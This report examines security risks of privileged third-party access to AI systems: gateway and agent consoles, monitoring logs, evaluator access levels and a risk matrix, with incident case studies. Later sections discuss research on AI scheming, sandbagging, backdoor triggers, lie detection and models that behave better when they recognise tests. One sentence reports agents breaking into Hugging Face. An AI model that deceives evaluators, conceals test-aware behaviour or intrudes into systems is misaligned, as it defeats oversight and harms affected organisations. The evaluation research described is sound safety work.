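# Security of Privileged Third-Party Access and Monitoring Consoles for AI Systems

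## What privileged third-party access is and who holds it

Privileged access to an AI system is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as reading other people's records, changing settings, inspecting the model's internals or stopping the system. It counts as third-party access when the holder is neither the system's developer nor an ordinary user. Software vendors, outside evaluators, auditors and regulators can hold it. Anyone who steals a privileged account gains its powers. Attackers therefore have good reason to target accounts that reach many AI systems at once.

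Much of this access runs through consoles, tools that let one operator watch or control many AI systems. A typical example is LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. A gateway passes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and usually holds the keys to all of them. Companies install one when many departments use AI models and separate arrangements become hard to manage. LiteLLM describes needs such as charging costs to the right business unit, giving teams different models and spending limits, and letting team leads manage only their own people. LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials* explains that an administrator enters a provider's key in the console once and can reuse it for further models. Staff instead get "virtual keys", which identify them to the gateway.

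The highest role in LiteLLM is the proxy admin. According to LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, a proxy admin can list every organisation, team, user and key on the platform and see what each spends. They can also change budgets, rate limits, roles and the models each team may use. A proxy admin can block a user by deleting their key, or block a team by cutting its budget below what it has already spent, because the gateway rejects requests from teams that have overspent.

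By default, the gateway does not store the text of prompts and answers. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes a console switch that turns storage on immediately, without a restart. A team can be exempted, but the proxy admin controls the exemption. In practice, the proxy admin can start reading most of what passes through the gateway at any time.

LiteLLM advises companies to reserve the role for the people who run the installation, who are often employees. A contractor or hosting company that runs the gateway for a client has the same powers but is a third party.

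### Who holds such access, and why

Agent-management consoles do a similar job to gateways, but for AI agents, which are models that act with some independence, for instance by opening files, running code or calling other software. Employees install agents on their own machines, often without telling the IT department, and Microsoft (2026) gives this as the reason for Agent 365, a console that became generally available on 1 May 2026. According to Microsoft, its administrators can install, publish, block, unblock and delete agents and assign them new owners, all from one registry. At launch, a preview feature could also list the agents that a company runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft promised that administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete those too. The partner services that Microsoft lists for the console include managed services, in which the partner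 keeps running and improving the setup. A client that buys one may well give an outside firm some of the administrator's powers.

Monitoring services mainly hold records. LangChain's LangSmith stores traces, which are step-by-step logs of what an AI application received, which tools it called and what came back. Developers want traces because a wrong answer from an agent that took dozens of steps is very hard to diagnose from the answer alone. Security teams want them to detect misuse. Monitoring services overlap with gateways, which can hold similar records. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, the logs for the company's AI gateway contain prompts, responses, token counts and costs, so anyone who can open them has access to monitoring records.

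Evaluators and auditors get access through the company that built the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a small but growing field. METR measures how far an AI can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute works on audits. Governments also have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

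Developers also test their own models, and they know far more about them than outsiders do. Hurel and colleagues argue that developers can still miss problems that outsiders can catch, because they work quickly and under commercial pressure. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information and time. Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, with support from Google, a developer that has an interest in how outsiders get access. Their study excludes regulators and law enforcement. Regulators get access through legal powers, while evaluators usually need an agreement with the developer.

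### Reading, stopping and changing

All these positions combine the powers to read, stop and change, in different proportions. Reading means seeing records, settings or a model's internals. Stopping means blocking a request, cancelling a key or shutting down an agent. Changing means altering settings, permissions or the model itself.

An Agent 365 administrator can view some things and change others. LiteLLM's "proxy admin viewer" can view everything the role covers on the platform but can't change anything. Hurel and colleagues make the same distinction for evaluators, separating read access to a model's internals from write access that modifies them or the safety controls. The distinction matters because tampering with a model affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, lasts only until the session ends. Their table of evaluator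 access has no separate entry for stopping a model, so an evaluator who finds something alarming will generally have to persuade the developer to act.

The power to stop AI systems is safe only in the right hands, though it can look harmless enough to grant freely for emergencies. An intruder who holds it can cut off every team in a company at once, or block the agents a hospital or bank relies on when they are most needed.

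Read-only access is even easier to give away. LiteLLM suggests its viewer role for finance teams, auditors and others who need to see the whole platform without changing it, and the role cannot create keys or raise budgets. The danger is that the records contain both confidential material, such as contracts that staff pasted in for a summary, customer complaints and unreleased code, and credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a system uses to verify who is making a request, and most systems accept a valid one from anybody who presents it. Users paste credentials into prompts, and tools return them in their results. LangWatch, another monitoring service, warns its customers that it stores these credentials in plain text when secrets redaction is off. Even someone with read-only access to the console can copy a credential and use it on any system it opens, with all the rights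 it carries there.

Vendors know about the problem and offer redaction, which replaces secrets with placeholders before anyone can read them. How much it catches depends on the product and on who set it up:

- LangChain supplies a tool that strips secrets from traces before they reach LangSmith, but developers have to add it to their own code and give it the patterns to look for.
- Grafana redacts email addresses by default in its monitoring product, while secrets redaction stays off until the customer enables it.
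- The gateway that LangChain offers does not scan system prompts (the standing instructions that an application gives a model) or the arguments that a model passes to its tools.
- LiteLLM masks known token-shaped secrets in stored prompts by default. A password that looks like an ordinary word could slip through.

Encryption offers limited protection. LiteLLM encrypts the providers' keys in its database but keeps logged requests and responses in plain text. Software bugs add to the risk. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one that could copy plaintext credentials into logs and traces.

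One power can also give its holder another. A proxy admin can gain access to prompts by changing one setting, and a viewer who finds a working key in a log may be able to change or stop things elsewhere. Hurel and colleagues similarly conclude that seemingly low-risk access for evaluators can lead to more serious exploitation. A role's title is therefore a poor guide to what its holder could do, and anyone who approves a read-only account should first look at a sample of what it will show.

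### Tenants, least privilege and blast radius

A tenant is one of several client organisations that share a console. LiteLLM uses the word for departments inside a single company, but in both cases each tenant should see only its own data and spend only its own budget. The people who run the console are not confined to one tenant, because they have to create the tenants and set their limits.

Least privilege is the rule that each account gets only the permissions its task needs. LiteLLM's defaults for ordinary team members follow it fairly closely. Members can look up information about their team's keys and check that the keys work, but they need a grant to do anything more, such as creating a key. Administrator roles limited to one team or one organisation are a paid feature, however, so a company on the free version can give someone only full control, view-only access to the whole platform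 or an ordinary user account. A contractor who needs to manage one team could therefore end up with control of all of them.

Standing access is permission that stays active even when nobody is using it. LiteLLM deletes a personal key when its owner leaves the platform, but a team's service-account key stays active after everyone who used it has left. This keeps the company's applications running, but it also means an attacker could find a working key years later. Hurel and colleagues count access that outlives its authorised period among their main risks for evaluators. The alternative is just-in-time access, which is granted for one task and expires automatically. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to other industries where auditors work from temporary accounts that disable themselves.

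Blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one account, key or tool. A thief with one employee's virtual key can run up charges on the models that employee is allowed to use, until the budget runs out. A stolen proxy admin account exposes every team on the gateway. Microsoft uses the term in the same sense for AI agents. In May 2026 it announced a map that would show the devices each agent runs on, the tool servers and identities connected to it, and the cloud resources those identities can reach.

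### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The damage that could result from misuse or compromise of an evaluator's access depends largely on how much of the model the developer exposes. With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and see only its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see or adjust some of the model's internals. White-box access opens all of the internals. The usual definition includes the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, so someone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

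Charnock and colleagues turned these terms into a scale of three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries through an interface; versions from earlier in training; a version without harmlessness training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; statements about internal test results; safety measures and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
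| AL2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities behind each word; the safety filters' responses | Configuration of tools and data access; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Full view of activations (the values the network computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (how its output responds to small changes inside it); training towards a goal that the evaluator defines; direct access to the safety filters | Contents of the training datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for employee access | More than 20 business days |

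At AL1, an evaluator might put a dangerous question to the version without harmlessness training to learn whether the normal model refuses because it cannot answer or because it was trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues report precedents for AL2, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work so that testers could look for weak points. An AL3 evaluator could search the model's activations for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers have tried such methods on models with public weights, but as of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

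Even at the lower access levels, it is hard to separate reading a model from changing it. From AL2 onward, evaluators can train the model further on their own data, which modifies the model or at least a copy of it. Reading is also risky at that level, because the probabilities the model assigns to each word can reveal details of its size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets.

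Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match the EU Code's standards of "appropriate" access, from "best practice" at AL1 through "the state of the art" to "more innovative" methods at AL3. They concede that others may interpret the Code differently, since it names those three standards but does not specify what depth of model access meets each one.

Hurel and colleagues borrowed the scale four months later, but the two versions differ. Charnock and colleagues place a model's raw written reasoning in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place it in AL2. More importantly, Hurel and colleagues include full read and write access to the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues do not mention the weights in their AL3 list, and they note that a developer can offer white-box methods through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement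 for "AL3 access" with one expecting a controlled connection and the other a copy of the model. It is safer to name each item in the agreement and state whether the evaluator may read it, change it or take a copy.

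## Estimating what one compromised console would reach

Estimating how far a thief could get with the third party's account starts with an inventory, preferably taken before anyone grants the access. Even an agreement that lists each permission does not show how far that is.

### From a list of accounts to a rating

The inventory covers every account and key that someone outside the organisation holds, including keys that one piece of software uses to log in to another. Most of these accounts and keys appear in the user lists of the gateway, the monitoring service and the agent console. Contracts and invoices reveal others, since a department may have hired a vendor and given it a login without telling the security team. Each entry needs a named owner and an end date.

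The estimate lists each account's powers (read, stop or change) and the number of tenants they cover. Logging in with a test account in the same role and trying those powers is better than copying the role's description. The list includes powers the holder could switch on, as well as those already in use.

Tracing what the account could reach next takes the longest. The trace starts with what a thief would find on the first day, such as stored prompts, other keys or the address of an internal server, and continues from each find until nothing new turns up. Attackers work the same way. In August 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, thieves used stolen tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to enter companies' Salesforce accounts, where they looked for cloud keys and passwords. The trace should also run backwards, to whoever could reset the account's password and to the suppliers whose networks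 the account depends on.

The rating comes last and should reflect the end of the trace. A workable rule is to rate an account high if a thief could use it to change or stop the systems of several tenants, or to copy something that nobody can take back, such as a model's weights. An account that exposes several tenants' records, or allows changes for one tenant, rates medium. The rest rate low. An invented firm whose gateway serves 200 tenants might end up with this:

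| Account | Powers | Tenants | What it could reach next | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who runs the gateway | Read, stop, change | 200 | The keys to every AI provider; all future prompts | High |
| Auditor's view-only account | Read | 200 | An administrator's key that someone pasted into a prompt | High |
| Former vendor's service key | Send requests; change one team's files through a connected tool | 1 | Nothing further | Medium |
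| Evaluator's key to one test model | Send requests, read answers | 1 | Nothing further | Low |

The auditor's powers alone would justify a medium rating, but the administrator's key in the records raises it. Deleting the key from the records isn't enough to lower the rating, because somebody may already have copied the key, so the firm has to cancel it. The former vendor's key is the easiest to deal with, since nobody needs it any more.

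### What sharing does to the odds

The contractor's account raises the harder question of whether 200 tenants should share a console at all. If 200 organisations each run their own AI system, and each system has a 2% chance of compromise in any year, an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 systems are compromised each year. If they instead share one console with better defences and a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the average falls to 0.01 × 200 = 2 systems.

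The losses are spread very differently over time, though. If the separate break-ins are independent, at least one system is compromised in about 98 years out of 100, but the chance of losing ten or more in the same year is below 1%. With the console, no systems are compromised in 99 years out of 100, and all 200 are compromised at once in the remaining year. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is nearly 10%.

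How much that matters depends on what the systems do. Four clinics that lose their AI systems can send work to their neighbours and call in the same few specialists to repair the damage, but two hundred clinics probably can't. Where the harm grows faster than the number of systems lost, the average understates the harm from sharing a console.

The example favors the console by treating it as the only way in. Attackers can usually still reach the monitored systems directly. If each system still has a 1% chance of being broken into directly, that adds about 2 compromised systems a year. This brings the average back to roughly 4, and the 1% chance of losing every system remains. A console that only monitors therefore has to prevent or shorten enough attacks to offset the risk it adds.

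The example also favours the separate systems by assuming that their break-ins are independent. Two hundred organisations that run the same software may share a flaw, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

### What the attacker stands to gain

The console's 1% also depends on how attackers choose their targets. An attack that costs $500,000 would lose money against a single system worth $50,000 to the attacker, even if success were certain. The 200 systems behind the console are worth $10 million together, so the same attack breaks even at a success rate of 5% (500,000 ÷ 10,000,000) and is profitable on average above that.

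The attacker's 5% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the defender's 1% is the chance of a compromise in a year, so the two figures are consistent only if someone tries about once every five years. A console worth attacking is likely to draw attempts more often than that, so a risk estimate made before it had many tenants will be too low afterwards.

Defenders can use the same calculation. If they split the console into five, with 40 tenants each and no shared keys or staff accounts, each part is worth $2 million and the break-even rate rises to 25%. If they keep one console but raise the cost of the attack to $2 million, the rate rises to 20%. If they instead limit the console to view-only access, and this cuts the value of each system to $10,000, the rate is again 25%. These figures assume a thief who wants money, but an intelligence service may pay far more than any market price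 for records about a few people.

### Concentrated targets and skilled defenders

Security researchers had this argument about encryption long before AI gateways existed. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) responded to the FBI's director and the British prime minister, who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted communications. It objected that somebody would have to hold the credentials that open everything, whether the platform, a police agency or a trusted third party. A thief who took those credentials would have the same access as the police.

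Engineers normally protect such valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them so that several people must act together. Abelson and colleagues thought neither was practical here because the police wanted data quickly. They extended the argument to systems that hand over plain text without decryption, citing Google's database of surveillance targets, which Chinese agents had hacked.

Other examples from Abelson and colleagues concern access built in for wiretapping. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful-access interface of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built for government wiretaps, it found security problems in every one submitted. Abelson and colleagues blame complexity for much of this, since each new feature can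 interact with others in unforeseen ways. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a feature that the police use covertly is hard to test.

Part of this applies to AI consoles. A gateway needs its provider keys for every request, so its operator can't keep them offline. An emergency stop also has to work quickly. But exporting all the records or appointing a new administrator doesn't have to happen within seconds, so an operator can put those powers behind a slower process that requires several people. The 2015 proposals also would have involved hundreds of thousands of developers and thousands of police agencies, a much larger scale than any console. Abelson and colleagues conceded that telecoms companies, which tend to use similar technologies, were more likely to have the resources to manage the weaknesses.

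That concession comes close to the usual defence of central access, which is that one skilled team can protect a console better than 200 small organisations can protect themselves. The defence is strong when judged by average losses. In the example above, central access has lower average losses once the team gets the console's yearly risk below 2%, provided the console replaces the separate systems' own risks. But even a very good team leaves some chance of losing everything, and a central body isn't necessarily skilled. Abelson and colleagues point to the US Office of Personnel Management, whose insecure infrastructure led numerous federal agencies to lose sensitive data.

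### Kaseya, 2021

Kaseya sells VSA, a console for managing other people's computers remotely. Many of its customers are managed service providers, firms that look after IT for small clients such as dentists and accountants. On 2 July 2021, a group affiliated with the REvil ransomware gang used unknown flaws in VSA to bypass the login and run commands. According to TechTarget, Kaseya's investigators found that the attackers then used VSA's standard functions to install ransomware on the clients' machines, and found no sign of tampering with VSA's code. Because such consoles are designed to install software remotely, the attackers needed no other way to spread the ransomware.

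Rapid7 (2021) quotes Kaseya's count from three days later: fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream of them. (The headline of The Record's *Kaseya* gives "more than 1,500", but the article itself has the correct figure.) The upper limits work out to about 25 downstream businesses per direct customer. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reports that about 70% of the affected customers were managed service providers.

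The attack reached only a small part of what Kaseya's software managed. ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack* puts the affected customers at roughly 50 out of 35,000. Kaseya estimated, in a statement quoted by Security Affairs, that its customers managed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 small businesses, so fewer than 0.2% of them were affected. All these numbers come from Kaseya, which had an incentive to keep them low. Cisco Talos (2021) warned that attackers could have compromised an organisation without managing to run the ransomware, and a count of ransomware victims would miss those cases.

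The Kaseya attackers broke into dozens of VSA servers that customers ran themselves, all with the same flaws, rather than into one central console, although people often cite the attack as proof that central consoles are dangerous. Kaseya also ran a hosted version, and the company found no evidence that any hosted customer had been hit, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It took the hosted servers offline anyway. Gately reports that Kaseya shut down access to the software within an hour of the first warnings.

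All of that favours the skilled central team, but Kaseya already knew about one of the flaws when the attack began. Cisco Talos recorded that Dutch researchers had reported it and were still working through the disclosure process with the company. The case also doesn't show what a successful attack on the hosted version would have reached. Running a separate copy of an AI gateway on a company's own servers limits the number of tenants behind each login but doesn't protect against a flaw in the software itself.

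### The telecoms intrusion, 2024

In November 2024, the FBI and CISA (2024) announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecoms companies. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. It also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. ASIS International names AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile among the companies affected, and Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) cites a Politico estimate of up to 80 telecoms and internet providers.

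This looks like the outcome that Abelson and colleagues had feared, but the public evidence doesn't show that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. At a December briefing, officials corrected early press reports that had described the wiretap system as the hackers' main target. It was "one of several targets", they said, according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*, and the hackers had probably entered different companies by different routes. Many of the routes matched existing weaknesses in the infrastructure, according to an official quoted by Axios. The evidence shows that intruders who were already inside copied court-ordered surveillance material, and that large, well-resourced companies failed to keep them out. At the time, officials could not say with certainty that the hackers had gone.

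The Greek case is stronger evidence for the concentrated-target argument because the intruders used the wiretap interface itself. The American case is more useful for tracing how far a compromise could reach, because a monitoring system may be secure against direct attack and still be compromised through the surrounding network.

The FBI had a similar breach of its own wiretap network in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), citing notices to Congress, reports that the intruders used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the FBI's security controls. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. The notices did not identify the intruders or specify which data they might have taken. CNN's first report on the incident, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’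 cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026), found no clear link to Salt Typhoon. An inventory that listed only people with logins would have missed the internet provider.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Counting keys and tenants works better for a gateway than for an evaluator's access to a single model. For evaluator access, Hurel and colleagues built the Access–Risk Matrix as part of their Google-backed study. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all, and published the matrix in May 2026.

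The matrix sets types of access against seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Model manipulation includes planting a backdoor, and safety bypass includes jailbreaks. Accidental exposure needs no attacker. Credential compromise covers stolen logins, and access persistence covers access that continues after its authorised period. Hurel and colleagues add a column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which they treat as an outcome of the others.

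A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that it helps meaningfully, and a low one that its contribution is indirect or limited. The number of access types varies within the paper. The executive summary gives six and the chapter on the matrix seven, but the matrix itself has eight rows, because it separates training data from evaluation data:

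| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, read | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials | – |
| Model internals, write | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | – |
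| Configuration | – | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and connections around the model | Persistence | Safety bypass | – |
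| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to the model's internals carries the most risk, and its four high ratings support this. They rank queries and evaluation data lowest, but configuration would rank below both on a simple count of high ratings, because it has none.

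The study presents its ratings as indicative expert judgements, informed by research and public incidents. Some of the threats are hypothetical. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of an event about the project, lists the difficulty of telling existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge. The study leaves out regulators, so the matrix has no ready-made rating for a regulator's console.

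The matrix's row for tools and connections has no rating for credential compromise, although this type of access includes login tokens and an earlier table in the paper lists credential compromise among the risks of such access. Anyone who uses the matrix to rate a gateway should fill in that cell, probably with "high". The matrix also doesn't account for the number of tenants, so an account that opens one client's system would get the same rating as an account that opens 200. The inventory and the arithmetic are therefore still necessary.

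### Rating a real request

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had not released to the public. A developer who faced the same request today would start with the row for reading model internals, where theft and accidental exposure are rated high, and reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation and credential compromise are rated medium. The high ratings fit what happened, since the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. This is an easy test of the ratings, though, because Hurel and colleagues knew about the leak and use it as their example of accidental exposure.

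The same row has no rating for access persistence, which is a serious gap for this request. The developer can cut off researchers who read a model's internals over a connection, but it cannot recall a file from their computers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also retrain it and remove its safety training, so the request is for write access too, at least to the copy. The sound way to rate it is to combine both rows and take the higher rating wherever they differ. This gives high ratings for theft, manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, accidental exposure and persistence.

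Dividing tenants among several consoles limits what any one break-in can reach, but giving copies of the weights to more recipients increases the risk, because each copy is the whole model. If 100 researchers each independently have a 1% chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer in that position would do better to keep the weights on one well-defended server and have the researchers work there.

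## Deciding how deep an outside evaluator's access should go

Keeping the weights on one well-defended server still leaves open what outside evaluators may see and do once they connect. Deeper access can reveal faults that don't show in a model's answers, but it also makes a leak more damaging. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model's internal parameters, and possibly its weights.

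An obvious rule is least privilege, which means granting only the access needed to answer the audit question. To follow it, a developer has to know what evaluators could learn at each level of access, and whether a less sensitive option, such as allowing more queries, would work as well.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this by varying the auditor's access, data and computing power at once. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, then the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries, and computing power meant the size of the probe, a neural network the researchers trained to carry out the audit. They ran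 every combination 64 times.

Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then estimated each gap with a probe that made 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs contain what the auditor needs, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

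Another audit tested whether the probe could detect cheating. A developer could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, for instance to hide discrimination. Using 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers simulated a careful developer who substitutes a similar input that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

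With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the result to about 0.69, which is still weak, although the average includes probes with a single query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data barely helped. With the raw score alone, the probe almost always caught a cruder cheat who ignored the model's confidence.

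The remaining audit tested lie detection on four language models with public weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset in which the models judge whether simple statements are true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The probe learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts and then classified replies about new statements. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 |
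|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

### Where more queries can replace access

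Additional queries made up for almost all of the missing access in the fairness audit, but for none of it in the cheating audit when the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers. In the lie detection audit, how well additional transcripts replaced access depended on the model. On average, 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer gave better results than 3,000 without any. The reverse was true for Mistral, and the two were practically equal for Gemma. A developer that set its access policy by testing Gemma would therefore badly underestimate how much access to a hidden layer helps on Qwen.

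Charnock and colleagues take a stricter view. They say different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes for each other, although one can partly offset another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If one query in a billion contains the trigger, 10,000 random queries have a 0.001% chance of finding it, and ten times as many queries raise that chance to only 0.01%. An evaluator who can examine the model's internals may not need to guess the trigger.

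Deeper access also helped less with new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on models that denied knowing something hazardous, gave a wrong answer to a hazardous question or misdescribed their own character. With access to every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong answers, going from word probabilities to full access lowered the score from 0.570 to 0.492 for Llama and from 0.558 to 0.471 for Mistral, both slightly worse than guessing. Adding transcripts of the familiar lies also lowered the average score on new lies whenever the probe had access to hidden layers.

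The likely cause is that the researchers produced the training lies by instructing the model to deceive. They did not run the probe on the instruction itself, but the model had processed it, and its hidden layers may reflect it. A probe could then score well partly by detecting the instruction, which would not help with a model that deceives without being told to.

These results don't establish how much access an evaluator needs to a frontier model. The classifiers have fewer than 900 parameters each, and the language models, though far larger, were tested with only one kind of audit, on benchmark data. The researchers also trained the fairness and cheating probes on more than 1,000 other models for which they knew the right answers, and no real auditor has such a set of models. Better methods might also get more out of the same access, so a poor black-box score doesn't prove that black-box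 access is insufficient.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access before these measurements existed, in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024). They argued that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. Charnock's paper, which Casper co-wrote, draws on that work for two of its main points: black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors, and white-box access gives evaluators many more ways to test a model.

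Later experiments gave mixed support for deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. They also cite a comparison in which white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) added that models increasingly recognise tests, which is a more pressing reason for deeper access. A model that can deceive and recognises a test may behave well until release. Evaluators can sometimes read in the model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the o3 model's reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

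A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It asks for access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safety measures. If a developer can suppress test awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent method.

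The o3 experiment is the stronger evidence because it shows that behaviour changed. But it required only editing the model's written reasoning, which a developer could allow without exposing any activations. The Mythos figures do depend on activations, but an internal sign of suspicion doesn't prove that the model acted differently. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends. Even so, its argument shows a limit to adding more queries, since a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can do so across 10,000 queries.

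Apollo also wants outsiders to get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Under the least-access rule, by contrast, the evaluator has to justify every addition, which is hard to do before seeing what it would reveal. A fair compromise is to start with limited access and agree in advance which results would trigger deeper access, such as text suggesting that the model recognised the test.

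The rule also fails if the developer chooses a question narrow enough to answer with shallow access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. Evaluators should write down their question before they negotiate access, and their report should state any part of the question that the developer refused.

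### Trade secrets and security

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with talks in autumn 2026, describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time.

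The worry is reasonable, especially when evaluators test several companies' models, because they still know how a company's safety filter works after the company cancels their credentials. But one of Reuters' sources said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers still can't tell whether the redacted information would have changed the conclusion.

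Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with controlled interfaces, logs, confidentiality agreements and on-site work. Apollo also considers white-box access compatible with security and suggests isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. For now, the developer's security objection is a good reason to refuse copies of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse a supervised connection.

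Developers could also give evaluators summaries of a model's activations instead of the activations themselves. The lie-detection probe used such summaries. For each reply, Goyal and colleagues averaged each hidden layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from as many as 8,192 numbers to 256. With a simple statistical method in place of the probe, using the uncompressed layer instead of the summary raised the score on Mistral from 0.971 to 0.994, and on the other models by less than 0.01. However, they compressed the data to suit small probes and did not measure how much the summaries would reveal to a thief, so a developer would have to check that before sharing them.

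### What counts as "appropriate"

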